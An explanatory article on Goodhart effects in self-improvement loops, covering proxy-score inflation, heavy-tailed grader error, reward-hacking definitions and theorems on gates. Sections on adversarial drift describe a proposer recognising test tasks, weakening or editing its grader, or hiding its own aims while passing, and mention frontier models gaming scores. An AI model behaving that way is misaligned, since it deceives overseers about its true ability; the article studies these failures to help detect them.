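# Goodhart effects in self-improvement loops that optimize their own score

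## How a self-improvement loop uses a score

A self-improvement loop proposes a change to a system, scores the changed system, keeps or discards the change, and repeats from the last version it kept. Engineers now run such loops on many kinds of AI software. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) lists programs that rewrite a language model's instructions, agents that revise their own memory and tools, and searches in which a language model rewrites code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey, divides the field by what the loop updates. Some loops adjust the model's numerical weights, which is slow and lasting. Others edit the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model, which engineers often call the harness. Those edits are quicker and easier to undo.

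Nearly all self-improvement loops use a score to choose which changes to keep. A Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when the score rises but the ability it is meant to measure does not.

### One round of the loop

A round begins with the proposer, the model or program that writes candidate changes. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the proposer is a language model. It reads a description of the task (school mathematics problems, for instance), the current instruction, and four questions it got wrong using that instruction. It then writes four new versions of the instruction.

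Next comes the grader, the code, test suite or model that turns a candidate's work into a score. Hu and Tang's grader runs every candidate on the same $n$ questions and marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). The gate, the rule that accepts or rejects, compares each candidate with the incumbent, which is the version currently in place. If $r(c, x)$ is the mark that version $c$ earns on question $x$, the measured gain of candidate $c'$ over incumbent $c$ is

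$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(c', x_i) - r(c, x_i)\right].$$

The simplest gate installs the candidate with the largest measured gain if that gain is above zero, and otherwise keeps the current version. The next round starts from whichever version is then installed.

Some loops keep more than one version of the agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code and picks the next parent from it, favoring agents with higher scores. The score still guides the search, but a low-scoring agent has a small chance of leaving descendants instead of none.

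### Why a score and not a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out what a loop would look like if it never had to trust a test. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The initial code contains an ordinary problem solver and, running beside it, a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher generates pairs, each made of a candidate rewrite and a proof. The machine runs the rewrite once it has a proof that

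$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

A proof that switching now is better than continuing to search already accounts for every better rewrite the searcher might find later, because continuing to search keeps those alternatives open. Schmidhuber concluded that each accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The same proof covers the effect on later self-changes, because the utility function counts the machine's whole future. He also argued that the machine could not install a bogus utility function full of easy rewards without first proving that the swap was useful under its current utility function.

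However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Its axioms may be too weak, since any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, or the proof may need more time and memory than the machine has. Schmidhuber thought this should not trouble anyone, because humans face the same limits. Zhang and colleagues wrote that in practice, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests can help a coding agent in the setup it was tuned for but confuse the agent in another. No known axioms determine how a particular language model will react to a particular tool, so someone has to try it. Zhang's team therefore replaced the proof with coding benchmarks, explicitly assuming that a higher benchmark score indicates a better programmer and that a better programmer will be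 better at modifying itself.

Testing changes was not new. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" let a learner modify itself, then undid the modifications that had not led to faster reward over its life so far. He considered it much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine, but he and his colleagues could run it. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to rewrite its own rules of thumb, relied on its user for grading, which limits a loop to the speed of the person reading its output. Ren and colleagues recount that the user interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

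A proof removes measurement error but does not fix a badly chosen utility function. In an example from Schmidhuber, if endlessly repeating one pleasurable action earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to repeat the action faster. He called such environments uninteresting, but they show that even with a flawless gate, the machine will optimize whatever quantity its designer wrote down.

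### Goodhart's law

Goodhart encountered the problem at the Bank of England, where he advised on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. According to his memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), he and his colleagues estimated around 1970 how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates, and found a stable relationship. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, because if the relationship held, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone.

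The relationship for broad money, which counts interest-bearing deposits, broke down within a couple of years of the Bank's 1971 reform. Goodhart put much of the blame on the reform. Banks now competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. These deposits increased the money supply without reflecting any growth in incomes. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, continued to match predictions. Goodhart noticed that in other developed countries in those years, too, the relationship nearly always failed worst for the measure the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

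Goodhart wrote, in what he calls a "jocular footnote", that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. According to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography, the first reference to this idea is in his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", from a conference in Sydney in July 1975.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about audits of British universities, and the sentence reworks a line Keith Hoskin had published the year before. One of her examples was exams. As everyone comes to expect a good result, the result becomes less useful for identifying good students.

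Strathern's sentence applies in many settings, but it leaves out the mechanism. In Goodhart's case, people changed their behaviour when the rules changed. A self-improvement loop can go wrong without anyone reacting, because a gate that picks the highest of several noisy scores will favour lucky candidates. This selection of luck is one of four mechanisms that researchers distinguish. Strathern's wording is also too strong as a prediction about loops. A score under pressure may still carry information, though less than before, and the loss can be measured.

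### Measuring the gap

The proxy score is the number the loop computes to decide what to keep. True performance is the ability that score is meant to measure. Researchers can't observe true performance directly, so they estimate it with tests the loop never used. The selection set contains the tasks used to decide which candidates to keep. The held-out set contains tasks that are never used for selection or as feedback to the proposer.

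Take an invented loop with 20 selection tasks and 1,000 held-out tasks.

| | Selection set | Held-out set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 10 of 20 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 2 points |
| Final version | 15 of 20 (75%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 19 points |
| Gain | 25 points | 8 points | 17 points |

Hu and Tang name the figures in the last column. A version's inflation is its selection score minus its held-out score, which is 19 points for the final version. The overstatement of a gain is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set, which is 17 points here. This equals the final version's inflation minus the starting version's, which was 2 points and due to luck. A loop shows proxy drift when the gap between proxy score and true performance widens from round to round.

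Gaps of this size are realistic for small tests. In Hu and Tang's main study, the final versions' scores were inflated by an average of 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

A held-out set is also a sample, so its scores are noisy. Even with 600 held-out questions, Hu and Tang put the standard error of a single candidate's effect at 1.5 to 2 points. A flaw in the grader does more damage, because both sets usually share the grader. If the grader marked an answer right whenever the correct number appeared anywhere in it, a candidate that replied with a list of fifty numbers would score better on both sets without being any better at mathematics. Its inflation would be close to zero. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the intended goal. Catching it requires a different grader or a different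 kind of task, and more questions of the same sort will not help.

### What a loop adds to ordinary optimization

Anyone who tests several options and picks the best tends to overestimate the winner. Statisticians know this effect from animal breeding and from companies' tests of rival versions of a web page. If the choice is made only once, the harm is limited to one disappointing result.

In a self-improvement loop, the selected candidate helps produce the next ones. Suppose an agent that rewrites its own harness accepts a change that scored well by luck but made it a slightly worse programmer. It then writes the next change with that reduced ability. The strength of this feedback depends on the loop's design. It is weak in Hu and Tang's loops, where a model with fixed weights does all the rewriting and only the text it starts from changes. It should be much stronger where the loop alters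 the code or weights that generate the proposals.

Loops also tend to reuse their tests, since good tests are expensive to write and run. Twenty rounds with four candidates each put eighty versions through the same questions, which gives eighty chances for a version to score higher because of a quirk in those questions. If a version wins this way, later candidates have to beat its inflated score, and one with a modest real improvement can lose to it.

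A system that edits code may be able to edit the code that grades it, or to read the answers. Such a change raises the score as a real improvement would, and a gate that compares only scores will accept it. The Gödel machine has built-in protection because it must prove that a rewrite is worthwhile under its current utility function before making it. A loop that relies on scores is protected only by the barriers its engineers add.

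### Four outcomes when the score rises

The invented loop's score rose by 25 points. Its log would look the same whether true performance rose by the full 25 points, rose by less (as in the table), stayed the same, or fell.

Whether a loop is worth running depends on whether its real gain is merely smaller than reported, zero, or negative. A loop that delivers 8 points for every 25 it reports may still be worth running. If there is no gain, the money spent on the loop was wasted and the reported progress is false. A loss is worse than stopping, and it can happen without any cheating. Hu and Tang consider a loop in which every proposal does equal, slight harm and each round draws fresh test questions. Some proposals still pass the gate by chance. Each of these shows a positive measured gain, but true performance drops slightly every time one is accepted.

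The outcome can also change during a run. Early changes to a crude starting point often help, while later ones may help less or do harm. So neither a rising score nor an inflated final score is enough to show whether a loop worked.

### Why the size of the real gain matters

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in a passage reprinted in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Ren and colleagues point out that Good offered no algorithm. An algorithm for this needs a way to tell which of two designs is better, which in practice means a score.

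Suppose a loop's score rises 10 percent every round. If ability also rises 10 percent a round, it reaches 6.7 times its starting level after twenty rounds. If ability rises only 3 percent a round, it reaches 1.8 times its starting level after twenty rounds and takes about 65 rounds to reach 6.7 times. If ability rises 10 percent a round for five rounds and then stops, it stays at 1.6 times its starting level, however high the score climbs. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody measures ability on a scale where 10 percent has so clear a meaning, but the difference between slow improvement and none does not depend on the scale.

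Six kinds of evidence help show which of these possibilities real loops resemble. Proofs about idealized loops are exact but apply only where their assumptions hold. In controlled experiments, researchers score every version on hidden tests and can see the gap open, though usually with small models and short runs. Case reports from artificial evolution and self-modifying agents show what can go wrong but not how often, since people tend to write up the striking cases. Developers and outside evaluators have caught frontier models gaming their scores during research tasks. Transfer tests check whether a gain carries over to new tasks. The machine learning field has also spent decades raising its scores on public benchmarks, with human researchers as the proposers, which is a far longer run than any automated loop has had.

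## Four ways a score and its target come apart

The hypothetical loop gained 25 points on its selection set and 8 on its held-out set. The difference could come from luck, a test that stops tracking the target at high scores, or a proposer that has learned what the gate accepts, and the right fix depends on the cause.

In a forum post called "Goodhart Taxonomy", which the EA Forum dates to 30 December 2017, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant listed four ways a score can diverge from its target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them in more detail. It describes a regulator that can see a metric but not its actual goal, and that admits only the states of the world where the metric exceeds a threshold. In a self-improvement loop, the gate is the regulator and the candidate versions are the states.

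### Regressional: selecting error along with ability

Any imperfect score reflects both ability and error. A gate that selects for high scores selects for both, so the winner's true performance tends to fall short of its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant and say that no inexact metric avoids it.

Write $U$ for the proxy score, $V$ for true performance and $X$ for the error, so that $U = V + X$. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, with means $\mu$ and zero. To predict $V$ from $U$, look for the number $b$ that leaves $V - bU$ uncorrelated with $U$:

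$$\operatorname{Cov}(V - bU,\, U) = \operatorname{Var}(V) - b\,[\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)] = 0.$$

This gives $b = \operatorname{Var}(V)/[\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)]$. For these normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so $U$ carries no information about the remainder $V - bU$, and

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \mu + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}\,(u - \mu).$$

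If $\mu$ is 0 and both variances are 1, a candidate measured at 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, because ability and error have identical distributions and so each contributes half of the 3 on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Its slope is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. When they saw true value fall as the proxy score rose, they inferred that the errors broke the formula's assumptions or that another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

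A loop can still get worse this way because its gate compares each candidate with the incumbent. Let $V$ now be the candidate's true gain, and suppose the average proposal is harmful, with $\mu = -2$ and both variances still 1. A candidate with a measured gain of 1 has an expected true gain of $-2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 2) = -0.5$. The simplest gate, which accepts any measured gain above zero, installs it. A candidate needs a measured gain of 2 for its expected true gain to reach zero. Hu and Tang describe an extreme case in which every proposal is slightly harmful, so no threshold on measured gain would help.

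An engineer can check for luck by rescoring the accepted version on fresh tasks of the same kind. This removes the lucky part of the gain but not the part that comes from a stable mismatch between test and goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Measuring the players again gives the same heights. Likewise, a benchmark written entirely in Python will keep rewarding Python tricks on fresh tasks, and only a different kind of test will show how much of the score they account for. In both cases the shortfall grows at a steady rate as the score rises. It also appears when the proposer has no feedback and no knowledge of the test, so the causal and adversarial variants can't explain it there.

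### Extremal: the relationship changes at high scores

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The metric may rest on a simplified relationship, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may behave differently beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument was built to measure.

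Suppose a loop rewrites a program and scores each version by its running time. Among ordinary rewrites, a faster program usually has a better algorithm. Past a certain speed, a program can only get faster by skipping part of the work. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional drift to interpolation and extremal drift to extrapolation. Extremal drift is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

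An engineer can test whether the relationship between score and target changes at high scores by using a fixed pool of candidates. They pick the highest-scoring of 2 candidates, then of 4, then of 8, and plot the winner's held-out performance each time. If the curve flattens or turns down, the relationship has changed near the top. Nobody edits the candidates between picks, so changes to them can't explain the result.

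### Why the tails decide

Even random error can produce such a turn, depending on how often very large errors occur. If one candidate has average ability and another is 3 points better, the first needs an error of 100 to score 100 points above the average, and the second needs an error of 97. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, the better candidate is about 20 times as likely to reach that score. At 200 points above the average, it is about 390 times as likely. With normal errors, raising the threshold therefore favours ability more and more.

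Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$. The better candidate is then 1.10 times as likely to reach a score of 100 and 1.05 times as likely to reach 200. Its advantage nearly disappears at extreme scores, because almost every winner gets there through one huge error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this in general. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent of true value and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and true value has a sufficiently thinner tail and a finite mean, then

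$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V].$$

As selection gets stronger, the selected candidates end up no better on average than a random pick. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected candidates grows without bound.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the limits that Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive in *Whether or Where?* apply more closely to a loop. The paper studies "best-of-N" selection, which generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

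| Error in the score | True value of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises toward the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises, then levels off above average |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average, after any early gain |
| Normal, but largest for poor candidates | Can end below average |

In the last row, error is no longer independent of ability. If poor candidates get the most erratic scores, they also get most of the extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have noisy scores. Nearly all the extreme scores then go to these mediocre candidates, so even very strict selection will not find an exceptional candidate.

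Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the reversal comes. Suppose that correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores. Correct answers score $d$ points higher on average, but the standard deviation is larger by $s$ among wrong answers. As the number of samples $n$ grows, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

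$$n = e^{d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation of scores is 0.5 points larger for wrong answers, the search starts to fail at about 7 samples. If the standard deviation is only 0.25 points larger, it starts to fail at about 3,000. A small change in how much the grader's scores vary on wrong answers can therefore determine whether a search fails almost immediately or works for as long as anyone runs it.

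A high overall correlation between score and goal offers little protection against Goodhart effects. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) suggest that when the error has a thick enough tail, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That means keeping about the top half when the correlation is 0.9, and the top 14 percent when it is 0.99. This is a rough guide, and in one of their own examples the harm starts only under much harder selection. They also simulated 100,000 content recommendation algorithms, using a measure that underestimated how much users would come to want whatever they had been shown. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, where the best available score was 56,539.

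Whether real graders have such tails has to be tested, and so far the bad cases look uncommon. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With one of these graders, Starling-7B, picking the best of 32 programs cut correctness by 16.5 percentage points compared with a random pick. These figures may not apply to loops that rewrite code, because such loops usually grade it by running tests instead of using a learned grader.

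The theorems describe unlimited selection, but real loops stop early. Gui and colleagues show that the result of picking the best of N candidates depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of scores. A loop that has tried eighty versions therefore provides little evidence about a flaw that affects one candidate in a thousand.

### Causal: acting on a correlate of ability

A gate only selects among changes, but a proposer that reads the failures and writes changes to fix them is intervening. Intervening can break a link between the score and its target that selection alone would have left intact. In Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, the metric tracks the goal through an indirect causal path, and acting on part of that path changes the relationship. For example, a teacher can alter the grades, which changes only the metric. Drilling students in exam technique raises their marks on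 two tests at once, and each test then predicts the other less well.

For most agents, passing command-line tasks is a sign of general skill at the command line, but adding notes on individual tasks to an agent's prompt raises its pass rate without improving that skill. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) describes a likely case. The researchers tuned a command-line agent with GEPA, an optimizer in which a language model studies an agent's logs and rewrites its prompt. The pass rate on the tuning tasks rose from 62.5 to 70.8 percent, while the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, many of them lessons about particular tasks. When the researchers added new tasks, the tuned agent passed 54.5 percent of the combined set and the original agent passed 56.8 percent. A 2-point difference with only two runs per task is weak evidence of harm, but the 8-point gain had disappeared.

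Comparing the edited agent with an unedited agent that has the same score, perhaps one built on a stronger model, can reveal a causal break. If the edited agent does clearly worse on held-out tasks, even at moderate scores, the edit has probably weakened the link between score and ability. Deleting the edit helps confirm this. If results then fall only on the tuning tasks, the edit was raising the score without raising ability.

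### Adversarial: a proposer that models the gate

In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two cases. In the first, the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and acts so that the regulator's choice serves the agent's goal. In the second, which they call a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

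The cobra effect can arise when engineers train the proposer on which of its changes passed the gate. This training rewards any change that passes, whether or not it improves the system. Instead of improving the system, a capable proposer might predict which tasks the gate will use and write code that recognises them, or it might weaken the grader. In the other adversarial case, the proposer has aims beyond acceptance. It could choose, from the changes that would pass, the ones that also advance those aims, and the score would not show that it had done so.

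In this variant, the proposer works through the other three, by adding to the noise, pushing the system to extremes or intervening on the metric, so the variant has no statistical pattern of its own. It differs from them because the gap between score and target depends on what the proposer knows. An engineer can test for this by falsely telling the proposer that a different grader is in use while leaving the real one in place. If the proposals start to exploit the nonexistent grader, the proposer is modelling how it is graded, since a gap caused by luck would not change in response to the message. But a very capable proposer might recognize that the message is false, so a negative result is less reassuring as the proposer improves.

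### Could a designer choose a safe score?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never mislead. They work with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns reward. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and under the true goal. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

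$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and no change that raises its expected value can lower the expected true reward.

A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a plan above one that the owner would rank higher. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth 1 point less to the owner.

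The robot has only eight plans to choose from. Once policies can also act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair is unhackable only if one of the reward functions rates every policy the same or both rank all policies in the same order. The argument is simplest for policies that may flip a weighted coin at the start. If the pair is unhackable and neither function is constant, some policy is best under both functions and another is worst under both. A weighted coin flip between these two policies gives a blend of them. Any third policy equals some blend in true reward and some blend in proxy reward. If the two blends differ, a blend halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore match each policy to the same blend under both rewards, so both rank all policies alike. The result still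 holds when only policies close to the best proxy score are considered.

A theorem guarantees that a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, and a loop scores only finitely many versions. But to build such a proxy, a designer would need to know how the true goal ranks the versions, and the loop lacks that information.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A pair can count as hackable because of policies that a search might never reach, so a hackable score may still work well in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard, in which the proxy must correlate with true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's. If the starting version is the base, the invented loop did not hack its score, since it gained 8 real points.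 This definition is more useful for judging whether a loop was worth running, but applying it requires first estimating true performance.

### When the variants mix

Manheim and Garrabrant note that several of these effects often occur together, which could make the labels less useful in practice. The experiments by Gao and colleagues are an example of this overlap. True reward rose more slowly than the proxy score from early on, which they attribute to regressional drift. It later fell, which regressional drift with normal errors cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value were not independent in those experiments, because light-tailed, independent error would have prevented the fall.

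The labels are still useful if they apply to parts of a gap instead of whole cases. Fresh tasks of the same kind remove the part due to luck in the choice of tasks. A different kind of test or an independent grader can expose much of what remains, and changing what the proposer knows shows whether it is exploiting the gate. The parts may interact, so they need not add up exactly. Still, an engineer who finds that most of a gap disappears on fresh tasks knows to add more tasks before rebuilding the grader.

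### What more data and better tests cure

Using more selection tasks reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't shrink any stable mismatch between the test and the goal. In the example where a measured score of 3 meant an expected true value of 1.5, suppose all the error came from the choice of tasks. With four times as many tasks, the error variance falls to a quarter and the expected true value rises to 2.4. With sixteen times as many, the expected true value rises to 2.8.

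More data can also improve a learned grader. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more human-style comparisons gave higher true reward and less drift. The returns diminish quickly, though. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits the peak true gain to $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases the square-root term only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Limiting extremal drift takes true scores of the extreme candidates the loop selects, and data from ordinary candidates are a poor substitute.

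A better test is the main remedy for stable mismatches, extremal drift and causal drift. It can include work outside the usual range, or tasks where the favoured trick is useless. It also helps against an adversarial proposer, but only until the proposer learns how the new test works, so lasting protection depends on limiting what the proposer can see and change.

The variants also change differently as the system improves. Luck matters more once the easy gains are gone, because the real differences between candidates shrink while the noise stays the same. If the variance of true value in the earlier example falls from 1 to a quarter, a candidate that scores 3 has an expected true value of 0.6. Luck's role grows this way whether or not the proposer has become more capable. Extremal and causal drift should worsen as the proposer gets better at finding unusual candidates and shortcuts.

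Adversarial drift depends on the proposer understanding how it is graded. A weak proposer cannot predict the gate well enough to exploit it, but exploitation gets easier every round if the loop keeps improving the proposer and leaves the gate unchanged. One result is evidence against this trend. Gao and colleagues optimized language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. However, neither model had been told anything about its grader, so the result is weak evidence about proposers that can read the grading code.

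## What formal results say about repeated updates

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no fully automatic gate can judge every possible change correctly, so building a better gate may not stop proposers from exploiting it. They also proved that a gate can judge a time-limited test perfectly and still accept a series of changes that makes the system worse.

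In their model an agent is a program, and its true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. No general procedure can tell which programs run forever, so the true score may be impossible to compute. The gate is also a program, but it must always stop and answer "accept" or "reject" when given an incumbent $p$ and a candidate $q$. A gate is sound if every candidate it accepts has a higher true score than the incumbent, and complete if it accepts every candidate with a higher true score than the incumbent.

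### A candidate that runs the gate

Theorem 1 shows that no gate that always stops can be both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, because rejecting everything makes a gate sound and accepting everything makes it complete.

Suppose someone offers such a gate, $V$, which outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject. Take an incumbent $p$ with a true score of 0, and write a candidate $q$ that works as follows:

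1. Run the gate on the pair $(p, q)$.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

The candidate needs its own code to carry out the first step, and a standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such a program exists. Because the gate always stops, so does $q$. Writing $J$ for the true score,

$$J(q) = 1 - V(p, q).$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

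Moser and colleagues show that some obvious ways around Theorem 1 fail. Letting the gate flip coins, so long as it is right at least two thirds of the time, doesn't help, because an ordinary program could work through the possible coin flips and take the majority answer, and the theorem applies to that program. Hiding the gate's code stops a proposer from building $q$ on purpose, but $q$ still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions. A gate that requires a proof, like the Gödel machine's, is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a fixed program, so whether people would do any better remains open.

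The candidate $q$ is contrived, and few real code changes would call the gate and then do the opposite of its prediction. Moser and colleagues describe the theorem as a worst-case result that does not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted kinds of change.

### Searching, with and without limits

A loop could work without judging every candidate correctly if it had a search that finds one improvement whenever the proposer can supply one. Theorem 2 shows that no such search can always stop, never return a non-improvement and work for every proposer. The counterexample is a proposer that offers the same candidate over and over. The candidate runs the search on this proposer, outputs 0 if the search returns it, and outputs 1 if the search returns nothing. The search therefore either returns a non-improvement or misses an improvement.

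Theorem 3 recovers the guarantee by adding limits. The search considers at most $B$ proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each candidate for at most $T$ steps. A candidate that has not answered by then gets a timed score of 0. With these limits, the search always stops. It returns the first candidate whose timed score beats the incumbent's, or reports that none of the proposals that arrived in time does.

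The contrived candidate is now harmless. The search takes more than $T$ steps because it simulates other programs for up to $T$ steps each. A candidate that runs the whole search inside itself therefore times out and scores 0.

Most real loops have timeouts and finite budgets, so Theorems 1 and 2 hardly constrain them. But Theorem 3 guarantees only that the timed score goes up.

### Ten tasks and a time limit

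Proposition 2 is about a loop that applies this perfect gate repeatedly. Moser and colleagues now score a program on $n$ tasks. The true score is the number of tasks the program eventually answers correctly, and the timed score is the number it answers correctly within $T$ steps.

The starting program answers all ten tasks correctly but idles for $T + 1$ steps before each answer, so its true score is 10 and its timed score is 0. Each update makes one slow answer immediate and replaces another slow answer with a wrong one.

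| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each one raises the timed score by 1, but each one also lowers the true score by 1. This mismatch is not due to chance, since the gate runs every task exactly, or to deception by the candidates. Fresh tasks with the same time limit would not reveal the loss either, because slow correct answers would still count as failures.

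A limit longer than the idling time exposes the loss, because the starting program then scores 10 and the final program scores 5. A gate with that limit would have rejected the first update, which takes the score from 10 to 9. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for everyday rounds and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. But the proposition holds for any limit that leaves time for a fast answer, so a proposer could build the same chain against the longer limit by idling longer. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the loss could build up if the proposer learns when the longer tests come.

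The example is milder than many real cases in one way: the true score can never be lower than the timed score, because an answer that is correct within the limit is also correct without it. After the fifth update both scores are 5, so any further accepted update must bring the true score to at least 6. A loop that reached a timed score of 10 would have regained all the true score it had lost. If a grader accepts wrong answers, the true score can fall below the measured score.

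The loss could also come faster than in the table. A program that answers one task immediately and fails the other nine has a timed score of 1, so the gate would accept it as the first update, and the true score would drop from 10 to 1. The proposition proves that harmful chains exist, but not how often a real proposer would write one, and Moser and colleagues do not claim that any particular system is broken. Such results rarely include rates. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), for instance, states that its main theorem on simulation gives no rate or effect size for real improvement.

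### When a fixed score must end in loss

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that the loss is certain under stronger assumptions. It models a robot working for a person who values several attributes of the world. These attributes all compete for limited resources, but the robot's score includes only some of them.

One example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and no attribute can go below zero. The true value is then 18.8. As the recommender shifts resources toward the scored attributes, the true value rises to 20, when all four equal 5. If the recommender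 continues until the score peaks, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the true value drops to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimizing any fixed, incomplete score leaves the person worse off than at the start, whatever algorithm the robot uses, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unscored attribute must be able to fall low enough. If the first condition fails, some incomplete score can be optimized without such a loss.

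The theorem describes the end point of optimization, but a loop may stop well before that, perhaps while the true value is still rising. The model also assumes a fixed resource limit, whereas a self-improvement loop is meant to make the system more capable, which could let it do better on scored and unscored qualities together. The theorem fits best where the trade-offs are rigid, as when an agent must divide a fixed number of steps between passing tests and checking its work.

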